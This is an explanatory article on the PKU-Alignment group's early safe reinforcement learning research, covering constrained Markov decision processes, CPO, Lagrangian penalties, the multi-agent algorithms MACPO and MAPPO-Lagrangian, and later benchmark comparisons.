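# The PKU-Alignment group's early research on safe and constrained reinforcement learning

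## The group and the problem of maximising reward under a safety limit

PKU-Alignment is a research team at Peking University, in Beijing, led by Yaodong Yang of the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It works on the alignment of large language models, which means getting the systems behind chatbots to behave as people intend. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* credits Yang's team with Safe RLHF (2023), among other results. Safe RLHF trains a language model to be helpful while keeping a separate measure of harm under a limit. The idea of a separate limit comes from safe reinforcement learning, an older field in which agents, mostly simulated robots, learn by trial and error under safety constraints. Yang and collaborators in several countries were publishing on it by 2021. Three of the four projects that PKU-Alignment pins to the top of its GitHub page are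 tools and benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, and the fourth is Safe RLHF.

The name PKU-Alignment probably dates from the spring of 2023, well over a year after the first of the early papers, so calling those papers the group's research is a convenience. The code index ecosyste.ms first logged the PKU-Alignment account on GitHub in mid-April 2023. By May, Ji, Zhou and colleagues were releasing a safe reinforcement learning toolkit under that name (*OmniSafe*, 2023). The toolkit's change log, which Safety CLI reproduces, has an entry for switching a link to PKU-Alignment.

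Calling this early work the PKU-Alignment group's is a little unfair to its other authors. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the algorithms MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, has two equal first authors: Shangding Gu of the Technical University of Munich and Jakub Grudzien Kuba of Oxford. Yaodong Yang is the corresponding author and the only one of the nine authors at Peking University. Gu is also first author and contact for the survey of the field, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022). Two of its eight authors, Yaodong Yang and Long Yang, were at Peking University, and the rest were in Munich, in London and at Tongji University in Shanghai. Yaodong Yang's career helps to explain the London names, since it included a doctorate at University College London and a post at King's College London before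 the move to Peking University, according to Peking University's *Yaodong Yang*.

### Why one score is awkward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each possible action. Training runs the policy for many episodes, which are complete runs from start to finish, and shifts those probabilities towards actions that led to more reward. This is useful because designers can train an agent to do a task they don't know how to do themselves, as long as they can score the result.

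But the designer then has to put everything they care about into the score. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated test environments, illustrates this problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed in advance and trips pay well enough, the car earns the most by driving recklessly. A higher fine could prevent this, but nobody knows how high it would need to be.

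Ray, Achiam and Amodei made two objections to fixed penalties in the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety, and even a penalty that yields a safe final policy does not ensure that the agent is safe during training. An experiment in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the first objection. The researchers rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost to leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward, so any usable weight lay between the two.

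The alternative is to keep separate scores for reward and collisions. The designer states how many collisions are acceptable, and the algorithm finds the penalty that reduces the car's collisions to that number.

This does not remove the need to define a collision. Ray and colleagues addressed the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They answered that methods for learning rewards from human judgements could also learn costs, and that prohibitions should carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. They presented the claim about prohibitions as a conjecture. OpenAI listed learning costs from human judgements among its open problems, and Safe RLHF later applied the idea to language models.

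### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form of the two-score problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, for which researchers usually cite a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. In the notation of the review by Gu and colleagues, the problem is:

maximise J(π) over policies π, subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m

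Here π is the policy, J(π) its expected total reward, Cᵢ(π) its expected total cost of kind i, and bᵢ the limit on that cost. A robot might have one cost for collisions and another for overheating. Written out, the two totals have the same shape:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]  and  Cᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The reward at step t is rₜ, and cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. E is the average over the randomness in the starting state, the agent's choices and the environment's response. A policy that meets every limit is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest J.

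The formula in the definition only requires cost to stay within the limit, although the review's prose describes the goal as maximising reward and minimising cost. A policy exactly at the limit is therefore as acceptable as one with no cost, and it is preferred if it earns more reward.

The safety limit applies to the expected total cost, so individual episodes can exceed it. Suppose the limit is 10 and there is no discounting. A policy with a cost of 0 in nine out of ten episodes and 100 in the tenth has an average cost of 10, so it satisfies the limit. That may be a sensible standard for wear on a gearbox, but it is plainly not one for injuries to bystanders.

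The review also describes a stricter alternative to limiting the expected total cost, a probabilistic constraint under which the total cost must stay within the limit with at least some chosen probability η. If η is 0.95, the policy just described would fail because it breaks the limit a tenth of the time. Other stricter versions limit the cost at each step or, as Ray and colleagues note, the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. Most of the CMDP methods in the review use cumulative cost, as do the algorithms described below.

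### Constrained Policy Optimisation

Linear programming solves a CMDP exactly when there are few states and the designer knows how the environment works. This method doesn't work when a neural network controls a robot's joints. The designer then can't tell whether a new policy stays within the safety limit until someone runs it, and running an unsafe policy is what the designer wants to avoid.

Constrained Policy Optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, estimates the new policy's cost from data that the current policy has already collected. The estimate uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state:

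A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and then follows the policy. The reward advantage is the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s). Using costs in place of rewards gives a cost advantage, Aᵢ(s, a), which is positive when an action is costlier than usual. A new policy that favours actions with high reward advantage and low cost advantage should earn more reward and incur less cost.

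It ought to, but only if it stays close to the old one. A very different policy would take the robot into states that the old data hardly cover, and there the estimates mean little. CPO therefore confines each update to a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the current policy. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they part. At update k, with current policy πₖ, CPO looks for the policy π that solves:

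maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to Cᵢ(πₖ) + E[ Aᵢ(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ bᵢ for every i, and average KL divergence from πₖ ≤ δ

The states in these averages come from the old policy's runs, and the actions come from the candidate policy. The left side of the cost condition is the current cost plus the predicted change, and δ sets the size of the trust region.

Because the prediction is approximate, the new policy can still break the limit. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how badly:

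Cᵢ(πₖ₊₁) ≤ bᵢ + √(2δ) · γ · εᵢ / (1 − γ)²

εᵢ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The bound shrinks with the trust region, as it should, but it can still be large. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times εᵢ. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when εᵢ is below roughly 0.07. The bound is therefore more useful as evidence that the design is sound than as a basis for certifying a robot.

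The working algorithm makes a further approximation, replacing the reward and cost terms with linear estimates and the KL term with a quadratic one. It solves this simpler problem, then shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold. If no permitted step would bring the policy within the limit, it makes an update only to reduce cost. In the 2017 experiments, simulated robots had to circle inside a safe area or collect apples while avoiding bombs. The algorithm kept costs close to the limit through most of training.

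### The Lagrangian method

The other standard approach turns the limit into an adjustable penalty. With a single cost, it replaces the constrained problem by the function

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − b)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on the cost. Training alternates between two moves. The policy changes to increase L for the current λ, and then λ changes according to how the policy did:

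new λ = max(0, λ + α (C(π) − b))

with α a step size. Over the limit, the penalty rises; under it, the penalty falls, though never below zero. This is the car's collision fine with a rule for setting it.

A small problem with one number in place of a policy shows the dynamics. Maximise 10x − x² subject to x ≤ 3. Without the limit the best choice is x = 5. With it, the best choice is x = 3. The Lagrangian is 10x − x² − λ(x − 3), and setting its slope in x to zero gives the best response to any multiplier: x = (10 − λ)/2. Starting from λ = 0 with a step size of 0.5:

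| Updates so far | λ | x | Excess over the limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 24.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4.13 | 1.13 | 24.23 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 3.84 | 0.84 | 23.66 |
| Eventually | 4 | 3 | 0 | 21 |

The final value of λ is 4, the rate at which the reward rises per unit of x at x = 3. Loosening the limit slightly would therefore raise the reward by about 4 per unit of loosening. The method is convenient largely because nobody has to guess this value.

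Its main weakness, shown in the fourth column, is that every value of x before convergence breaks the limit. The excess shrinks by only a quarter at each update and takes 19 updates to fall below 0.01. Achiam and colleagues note that methods of this type guarantee a safe policy at convergence, but not the policies in between. Breaking the limit during training hurts nobody in a simulator, but it might on a factory floor.

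Larger steps can make x overshoot the limit. With a step size of 3, x goes 5, 2, 3.5, 2.75, 3.13, crossing the limit repeatedly before it settles. With a step size of 5, it alternates between 5 and 0 forever. Real training is harder because the policy does not jump to its best response and the cost estimates are noisy, so the multiplier is always reacting to outdated information. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the cycle of too little penalty followed by too much, and adds a second penalty that responds to a violation immediately. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) borrows from control engineering for the same purpose, treating the cost as a quantity to regulate, as a thermostat regulates temperature.

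One could also start with a high λ and let it fall. In the small problem, λ = 8 gives x = 1, which is safe but earns a reward of only 9, and x then approaches 3 from below. Achiam and colleagues tried this on their simplest robot with a starting multiplier of 1,000, which kept the cost within the limit but substantially reduced the reward. They doubted that it would work in general, because a robot can learn a new skill after the penalty has fallen. Their four-legged robot was roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update, and its costs then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

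CPO avoids the lag by computing fresh multipliers at every update. Because its cost prediction is exact in the small problem, it would climb from x = 0 in short steps and stop at 3 without crossing the limit. CPO did better than the Lagrangian approach in the 2017 experiments. Two years later, Ray and two colleagues, including CPO's first author, Achiam, found that it did poorly beside the Lagrangian methods on the Safety Gym environments. In the 2021 paper, Gu and colleagues wrote that solving a constrained problem at every update is cumbersome to implement, and that the Lagrangian methods had been impressive on safety but poor on reward. They adapted both approaches to teams of agents, deriving MACPO from CPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian from the adjustable penalty.

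## How MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train a team of agents

Training each agent in a team to be safe by itself isn't enough, because whether one agent's choice is dangerous depends on what the others choose. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with two cars that reach a junction without traffic lights. Either car could cross safely if the other waited, but they crash because each decides to cross without noticing the other.

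### The constrained Markov game

Their mathematical framework is the constrained Markov game, a CMDP with several agents. At each step, every agent i observes the state and chooses an action aᵢ using its own policy πᵢ. The individual policies together form the joint policy π. All the agents receive the same reward R, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions, but each agent has its own costs and limits. With one cost per agent, the problem is:

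maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, a₁, …, aₙ) ]

subject to Cᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aᵢ) ] ≤ bᵢ for every agent i

The actions in both sums are those at step t. An agent's cost at each step depends on the state and its own action, not on the other agents' actions at that step. If both cars set off at once, neither car's cost can reflect the danger until the next step, when the state contains two cars in the same place. Gu and colleagues defend this as realistic because an action often has a local effect first and harms others later. For example, a car that runs a red light may disrupt traffic and create hazards for other cars a little later.

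Separate costs are less suitable when the team causes harm jointly. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three warehouse robots pushing one large payload. If the payload is about to hit an obstacle, it is hard to say which robot should receive the cost. Assigning it equally to all three can leave them deadlocked, when the right response is for one robot to push sideways while the other two carry on.

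### Updating one agent at a time

MACPO's method of raising the reward comes from HATRPO (Heterogeneous-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation). Kuba, Chen and colleagues introduced HATRPO for teams without safety limits in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and named safety constraints as their next step. Kuba and Yaodong Yang worked on both that paper and the MACPO paper.

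HATRPO deals with a problem that arises even without costs: agents that each improve their own policy can make the team worse off. Kuba and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents each choose a number and the team's reward is the product. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the means start at −0.25 and 0.25. Agent 1 sees that agent 2's mean is positive, so it should raise its own. Agent 2 sees that agent 1's mean is negative, so it should lower its own. With a KL limit of 0.5, each mean can move by 1:

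| | Mean of agent 1 | Mean of agent 2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Both agents move at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| Agent 1 moves, then agent 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.94 |

In the last row, agent 2 moves in the right direction because it responds to agent 1's new mean, which is positive. HATRPO therefore updates the agents one at a time, and each agent accounts for the changes earlier agents made.

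The mathematical basis for this is the advantage decomposition. For two agents it is:

A(s, a₁, a₂) = A(s, a₁) + A(s, a₂ | a₁)

The left side is the advantage of the joint action. On the right, A(s, a₁) is the advantage of agent 1's action when agent 2 behaves as usual, and A(s, a₂ | a₁) is what agent 2's action adds once agent 1 has acted. If Q(s, a₁) is the expected total reward after agent 1's action, averaged over what agent 2 might do, then the two terms are Q(s, a₁) − V(s) and Q(s, a₁, a₂) − Q(s, a₁). Adding them cancels Q(s, a₁) and leaves Q(s, a₁, a₂) − V(s), which is the joint advantage. The same cancellation works for any number of agents in any order, without assuming anything about how the team's reward splits between them. Gu and colleagues credit the identity to another 2021 paper led by Kuba, on the variance of multi-agent policy gradients.

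Kuba and colleagues combined the decomposition with the trust region. They showed that the team's new reward is at least its old reward plus one term for each agent. Each term is the agent's predicted gain minus a penalty proportional to how much its policy has changed. An agent can always get a term of zero by leaving its policy unchanged, so if each agent maximises its term, no term is negative and the team's reward cannot fall.

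This works in any order, but HATRPO draws a new random order for every round. With random orders, training converges towards Nash equilibria, which are joint policies that no agent can improve by changing its own part alone. An equilibrium can still be poor for the team. In the number game, two means of zero give an expected reward of zero, and this is an equilibrium because neither agent can change the reward alone. The agents could raise it by moving together.

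HATRPO also gives each agent its own network, whereas MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), a popular earlier method, usually trains one network for all of them. Kuba and colleagues use a game to show how much reward a team can lose by sharing a network. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the team scores only if the first half of the agents choose one number and the second half choose the other. With ten agents, the best shared policy earns 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.2%, of the achievable reward.

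### Keeping each agent within its limit

To add safety limits, Gu and colleagues needed to predict how an agent's cost changes when everyone's policy changes. Their answer is Lemma 4.3. For an old joint policy π and a new one π′, it gives the bound:

Cᵢ(π′) ≤ Cᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π′ᵢ) + νᵢ Σₕ D(πₕ, π′ₕ), where νᵢ = 4γ max|Aᵢ| / (1 − γ)²

Lᵢ(π′ᵢ) is the predicted change in agent i's cost from its own new policy. The agent can compute this from its cost advantages in the states that the old policy visits. D(πₕ, π′ₕ) is the KL divergence between agent h's old and new policies in the state where they differ most, and the sum runs over all the agents. The factor νᵢ grows with agent i's largest cost advantage, max|Aᵢ|. The bound is convenient because the other agents' new policies affect it only through how far they are from the old ones, so agent i can predict its own cost without using the details of their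 changes.

In the theoretical algorithm, the agents take turns in random order. Each one maximises its predicted gain minus the penalty for moving, as in HATRPO, but it must now meet two conditions. Its own cost, according to the bound, must stay within its limit. Its step must also be small enough for the other agents' remaining room under their limits. For the first agent to move, this cap is:

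D(π₁, π′₁) ≤ the smallest value of (bₗ − Cₗ(π)) / νₗ among the other agents l

Later agents have caps that allow for the room that earlier updates have used.

According to Theorem 4.4, the team's reward never falls under this algorithm, and every agent stays within its limits at every iteration. If the team is within its limits, an agent can always meet both conditions by keeping its current policy, which adds no cost and uses none of the other agents' remaining room under their limits. Keeping the policy gains nothing, but the best permitted choice must be at least as good, so the reward cannot fall. The caps stop the agents from collectively moving further than any agent's remaining room allows, and Lemma 4.3 is supposed to guarantee that this keeps costs within the limits.

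### A flaw in the cost bound

The reward half of this argument is sound. The cost half is not, because Lemma 4.3 as printed does not hold in general.

Suppose that car 1 is parked, and car 2 decides at each step whether to drive close to it. Car 1 has a cost of 1 on every step that begins with car 2 close by. If car 2 starts at a distance and drives close with probability p at each step, car 1's expected discounted cost is 99p when γ = 0.99. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles this cost from 9.9 to 19.8. But nothing car 1 does affects its cost, so its cost advantages, L₁ and ν₁ are all zero, and Lemma 4.3 implies that its cost cannot rise. The algorithm would also put no cap on the size of car 2's policy update, so if driving close earned reward, car 2 could keep raising p until car 1 was over its limit.

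The mistake is that Gu and colleagues average agent i's cost advantage over the other agents' old policies, which leaves out the direct effect of the other agents' new actions. For a small change in p, that effect is proportional to the change, while the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so any fixed multiple of the KL divergence is too small to cover the effect when the step is small enough. A valid version of the lemma would need cost advantages for joint actions. Agent i would then have to know the others' new policies to predict its own cost, which would make the lemma much less convenient.

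### How small a guaranteed step would be

Even if the bound held, it would allow only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, and a largest cost advantage of 1, ν is 4 × 0.99 / 0.01², or 39,600. If another agent is one unit below its limit, the first agent may move by a KL divergence of at most 1/39,600, or about 0.000025. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, this shifts the mean by 0.7% of a standard deviation.

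In their experiments with the MuJoCo physics simulator, Gu and colleagues allowed a KL divergence of 0.0065, about 257 times as much. To justify an update of that size, every other agent would need 257 units of room. No meaningful limit could leave so much if each time step costs at most 1, because the discounted total cannot exceed 100. If the maximum cost advantage were 0.01, about 2.6 units would be enough. But the real gap may be wider, because Gu and colleagues limited the average KL divergence across states, while the theory limits the largest.

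When one agent is exactly at its cost limit, the others cannot change their policies. If car 1 is at its limit and car 2 moves first, car 2's cap is zero. Car 2 must keep its policy, even if a change would make car 1 safer, until car 1 takes its turn and lowers its own cost. This is a problem because the policy with the highest reward often lies at a limit, so the team would tend to get stuck as it approached that policy.

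The theorem also assumes a feasible starting policy. It guarantees that the limits hold at every iteration, including the starting one, and an agent over its limit would give the others a negative cap, which not even an unchanged policy can satisfy. A comment in the pseudocode nevertheless allows unsafe starting policies and points to the experiments. Only experiments, then, support starting from an unsafe policy. The same is true of using neural networks, because the theoretical algorithm needs the exact advantage of every action in every state, which a network trained on samples can only estimate.

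### MACPO

MACPO is the closer of the two practical algorithms to the theory. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The team runs its current joint policy and records what each agent observed and did, along with the rewards and costs.
2. One value network for the whole team estimates the reward advantages of joint actions. Each agent has separate networks for its costs.
3. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
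4. Each agent in turn updates its policy and adjusts the data for the next agent.

The adjustment in the fourth step lets later agents account for earlier agents' updates. The algorithm multiplies each recorded reward advantage by the new probability of the earlier agent's action divided by the old one. If agent 1 is now twice as likely to do what it did at some recorded moment, that moment counts twice as much when agent 2 updates. The team therefore needs only one estimate of the joint reward advantage, rather than a separate one for every agent.

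The update itself is essentially that of CPO. If x is the change in the agent's network parameters, MACPO solves:

maximise gᵀx subject to d + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g is the slope of the predicted reward, b is the slope of the agent's cost, and d is the agent's current cost minus its limit. H is the Hessian of the average KL divergence, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction.

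These are the same linear and quadratic approximations as in CPO, and the safeguards are also the same. A line search shortens the step until the reward improves and the cost is within the limit, as estimated from the recorded data, and a recovery step only lowers the cost.

The practical problem drops the cap based on the other agents' room. Each agent checks only its own costs, and δ is fixed however close the others are to their limits. The agents still coordinate on reward through the adjusted data, but nothing similar keeps one agent's update from raising another agent's costs. In the example of the parked car, MACPO would give car 2 no reason to keep its distance. A designer could fix this by giving car 2 its own cost for driving too close, but then the safety would come from a well-chosen cost function and not from the algorithm.

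### MAPPO-Lagrangian

MACPO requires a lot of computation because it uses the Hessian, a matrix with one entry for every pair of parameters. A policy network with 10,000 parameters has a Hessian with 100 million entries. MACPO can avoid inverting this matrix directly, but Gu and colleagues still describe the algorithm as computationally demanding in their review. They note that MAPPO-Lagrangian is easier to implement and takes less time on most of the difficult tasks.

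MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps the random order and the adjusted data, but it replaces the constrained problem with an adjustable penalty. For each recorded action, it combines reward and cost into one score:

combined advantage = reward advantage − λ × cost advantage

If there are several costs, it subtracts one such term for each. The agent then makes actions more likely if their combined advantage is high and less likely if it is low.

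MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps its steps small by using the clipped objective of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This objective uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and Gu and colleagues set the clipping range at 0.8 to 1.2. If a good action had a probability of 10%, the objective rewards the agent for raising it to 12% but not for going further. Larger changes are still possible, so clipping is a looser restraint than MACPO's trust region. It also needs only first derivatives, not a Hessian.

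On its turn, each agent makes five passes over the data, updating its policy and then its multipliers on each pass. In the pseudocode, λ restarts from zero at the beginning of every turn. In the standard Lagrangian method, the multiplier carries over between updates, so it grows if a violation persists. The published settings include an unexplained "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78, so the program used in the experiments may have worked differently from the pseudocode.

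Gu and colleagues acknowledge that five passes may not be enough to solve the constrained problem early in training, and suggest making more if necessary. They describe MACPO's constraints as hard and MAPPO-Lagrangian's as soft, but in the abstract they omit this distinction and claim that both methods guarantee that the reward never falls and that the constraints are satisfied at every iteration. This overstates the paper's own result, because Theorem 4.4 applies to the theoretical algorithm, which neither practical method implements exactly.

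In the later review, Gu and colleagues are more careful about MAPPO-Lagrangian, writing that it "does not guarantee hard constraints for safety", but they still say that MACPO satisfies the constraints in theory at each iteration. Zheng and colleagues doubt both methods. They point out that sampling errors, local approximations and limited line searches prevent practical MACPO from guaranteeing safety on every run, and that MAPPO-Lagrangian, a first-order method, does not inherit the theoretical guarantees. Despite its hard constraints, MACPO can also be less reliable in practice. In simulations reported in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), it finished over tight limits on two ant-robot tasks where MAPPO-Lagrangian met them.

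Later theory has strengthened the reward guarantee more than the safety guarantee. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a general framework that gives direct theoretical support to HATRPO's practical update, which limits the KL divergence. However, HATRPO has no safety constraints. For teams that do, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed another method that needs only first derivatives in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, but they claimed only an approximate upper bound on the worst constraint violation.

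## What the robot tests and the review of the field showed

The evidence for MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian is mainly experimental, because the theory guarantees little about the practical algorithms. No public benchmark for safe multi-agent learning existed in 2021, so Gu and colleagues built two by adding hazards to existing robot simulators.

### The Safe Multi-Agent benchmarks

The first benchmark, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, consists of walking and running tasks. Most of its "agents" are parts of one robot's body. In the task 2x4-Ant, two agents each control four joints of a four-legged robot, and in 4x2-Ant, four agents control two joints each. The second, Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, divides robot arms among agents in the same way. The arms lift or stack objects without bringing the gripper within 2 cm of the table, or two arms work together to push a peg into a hole.

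Every hazard has the same price, a cost of 1 for each step on which the robot is in danger:

| Task | A step costs 1 if | Limit | Share of steps that may be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | the robot is within 1.8 m of a wall or has toppled | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| ManyAgent Ant | the robot is within 1.8 m of a wall or has toppled | 1 | 1% |
| HalfCheetah | the robot is within 9 m of a moving bomb | 5 | 5% |
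| Two-arm peg in hole | the peg is too close to a forbidden area | 30 | 30% |

The last column is calculated from the definition of total cost. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is in danger on a constant fraction of its steps has a discounted total cost of 100 times that fraction. By this measure, the limits range from strict to very loose.

In the MuJoCo tasks, the cost depends on the position of the robot's torso, so all the agents on one robot incur the same cost at the same moment. This makes the tasks easier in one respect than the constrained Markov game they are meant to represent, because a leg can't endanger another leg while staying safe itself, as car 2 could with the parked car. The benchmark is a reasonable test of whether several networks can jointly keep one body out of danger, but a poor test of whether separate robots, each with its own costs, will avoid endangering one another.

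### The 2021 experiment

Gu and colleagues compared their algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with three others, using five random seeds. IPPO trains each agent independently with PPO, MAPPO is the popular multi-agent version of PPO, and HAPPO is a relative of HATRPO that uses PPO's clipping. These three optimize only for reward, and they exceeded the cost limits by a wide margin. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian started from unsafe policies but quickly brought their costs close to zero and kept them there. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian was less precise early in training.

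Safety reduced reward somewhat, since neither method earned more than HAPPO on any task. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it even earned more than MAPPO, which had no safety constraints. Gu and colleagues published these results as learning curves without a table of final values, so the gaps are hard to quantify.

The near-zero costs are a little odd where the limit was loose. If danger and reward conflicted, a good policy would accept costs up to the limit to earn more reward. In the peg task the limit was 30, and the robots' costs were close to zero. Either the robots could be safe in that task without giving up much reward, or the algorithms were more cautious than necessary.

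The choice of comparison algorithms is a bigger problem. They were not trained to reduce the cost, so beating them on safety is a low bar. Gu and colleagues discuss two earlier safe methods, CMIX and Safe Dec-PG, but tested neither, and they did not try MAPPO with a fixed penalty for danger. They also designed the benchmarks and chose the limits. The experiment is good evidence that both algorithms can keep a simulated robot away from walls and bombs, but it provides no evidence that they do so better than other safe methods.

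### The journal version and a successor

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a later version of the paper in June 2023, as "Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control". Four of the nine original authors remained, including Gu, Kuba and Yaodong Yang, and three others joined them. By then a third benchmark existed, Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, in which the agents control parts of robot hands. It runs its simulations on a graphics processor, and Gu and colleagues wrote in their review that it was almost ten times as fast as the first two benchmarks on the same server.

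The same year, Zhao and Yang made the first comparison with another safe method, testing their algorithm, MAFOCOPS, against both 2021 algorithms on the MuJoCo and Isaac Gym tasks. MAFOCOPS first computes an ideal new policy, without requiring that a neural network be able to represent it. To do this, it multiplies the old probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's reward advantage and shrinks with its cost advantage. It then trains the network to imitate the resulting policy.

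All three safe methods met the limits on the MuJoCo tasks, and MAFOCOPS had the best reward overall. But the limits were much looser than in 2021, at 50 for Ant, 25 for ManyAgent Ant and 30 for HalfCheetah. Zhao and Yang had set them at half the cost that ordinary algorithms incurred after a million samples.

Their more useful findings concern stability and scaling. MAPPO-Lagrangian needed different settings for each type of robot, whereas one group of settings worked for MACPO and MAFOCOPS throughout the benchmark. On the robot hands, MAPPO-Lagrangian was slow to become safe, and in one task its cost then dropped suddenly, along with much of its reward. MACPO's reward was steadier there but ended below that of MAFOCOPS. MACPO also did worse on ManyAgent Ant when six agents shared the robot, which Zhao and Yang attribute to its growing computational burden. Yaodong Yang is also a corresponding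 author of this paper, so it compares related methods from overlapping groups and is not an independent test.

### Independent comparisons

Zheng and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, published a much less flattering comparison in October 2026. They used six training seeds and gave every algorithm the same number of simulation steps. In their first task, three agents push a package around circular obstacles to a goal. With one obstacle, the percentages of test episodes were:

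| Method | Reached the goal | No collision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |

MACPO never delivered the package and still collided in about nine episodes out of ten. MAPPO-Lagrangian collided less often than MAPPO, but it also delivered the package so much less often that it made slightly fewer safe deliveries. With more obstacles, its safe delivery rate was higher than MAPPO's, at 4.5% against 2.5% with two obstacles and 2.2% against 1.0% with three. SafeDiSTL, the researchers' own method, reached 16.2% with two obstacles but only 3.5% with three, so all the methods usually failed in the hardest version.

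The older methods did better on the other two tasks. In one, four agents had to pass through narrow gaps without losing radio contact. MAPPO-Lagrangian kept contact throughout 56.6% of episodes, about as often as SafeDiSTL at 54.7%, while MACPO both kept contact and reached the destination in only 4.4%. In the other, six agents controlled the flow of vehicles into a city centre with a congestion limit. All the safe methods nearly eliminated overloading. MACPO completed 47.6% as many trips as MAPPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian 42.5% and SafeDiSTL 71.4%.

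These tasks suit SafeDiSTL, which was designed to divide a team's shared cost among its members. It differentiates through the simulator to find how strongly each agent's action affected the violation, information the older algorithms don't have. It also counts a violation only when it is the worst so far in the episode, while the others received a cost at every step. But the torso costs of 2021 were also shared, so shared costs alone can't explain why an algorithm that did well on the Ant tasks failed completely with a package. MACPO's score of zero may partly reflect poor tuning.

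In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) also object that MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian do not allow for agents that see only their own surroundings, and that they offer no solution when an agent has several constraints. The first criticism is fair for the theory, in which every policy depends on the full state, but in the pseudocode each agent acts on its own observations. The second is partly right, since MACPO's update accepts any number of costs but its recovery step works for only one.

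Du and colleagues keep MACPO's agent-by-agent updates but repair the recovery step by weighting the broken constraints according to how badly the agent has broken them. The weights are exponential, so if an agent exceeds one limit by 1 and another by 2, the second gets 73% of the weight. They also replace the usual networks with graph networks, which accept any number of neighbours, so that a team trained on a small task can move to a larger one without retraining. In a test with two agents and two obstacles, they allowed either 1 or 6 collisions per 100-step episode. The average number of collisions settled near the limit in each case, and the agents took visibly longer routes under the stricter limit.

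### When the limit is zero

For many hazards the natural limit is no violations at all. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, cite several earlier studies in which Lagrangian methods trained unstably and ended with poor policies under a limit of zero. The rule for updating the multiplier helps to explain why. With b = 0 it becomes:

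new λ = max(0, λ + α C(π))

With a cost limit of zero, λ can rise but never fall, because costs are never negative. A policy that explores at random will occasionally touch an obstacle, and each contact permanently raises the penalty. Eventually the penalty is so large that the reward hardly affects training. If the limit is slightly above zero, λ can fall whenever costs are below it, but the designer then accepts some violations.

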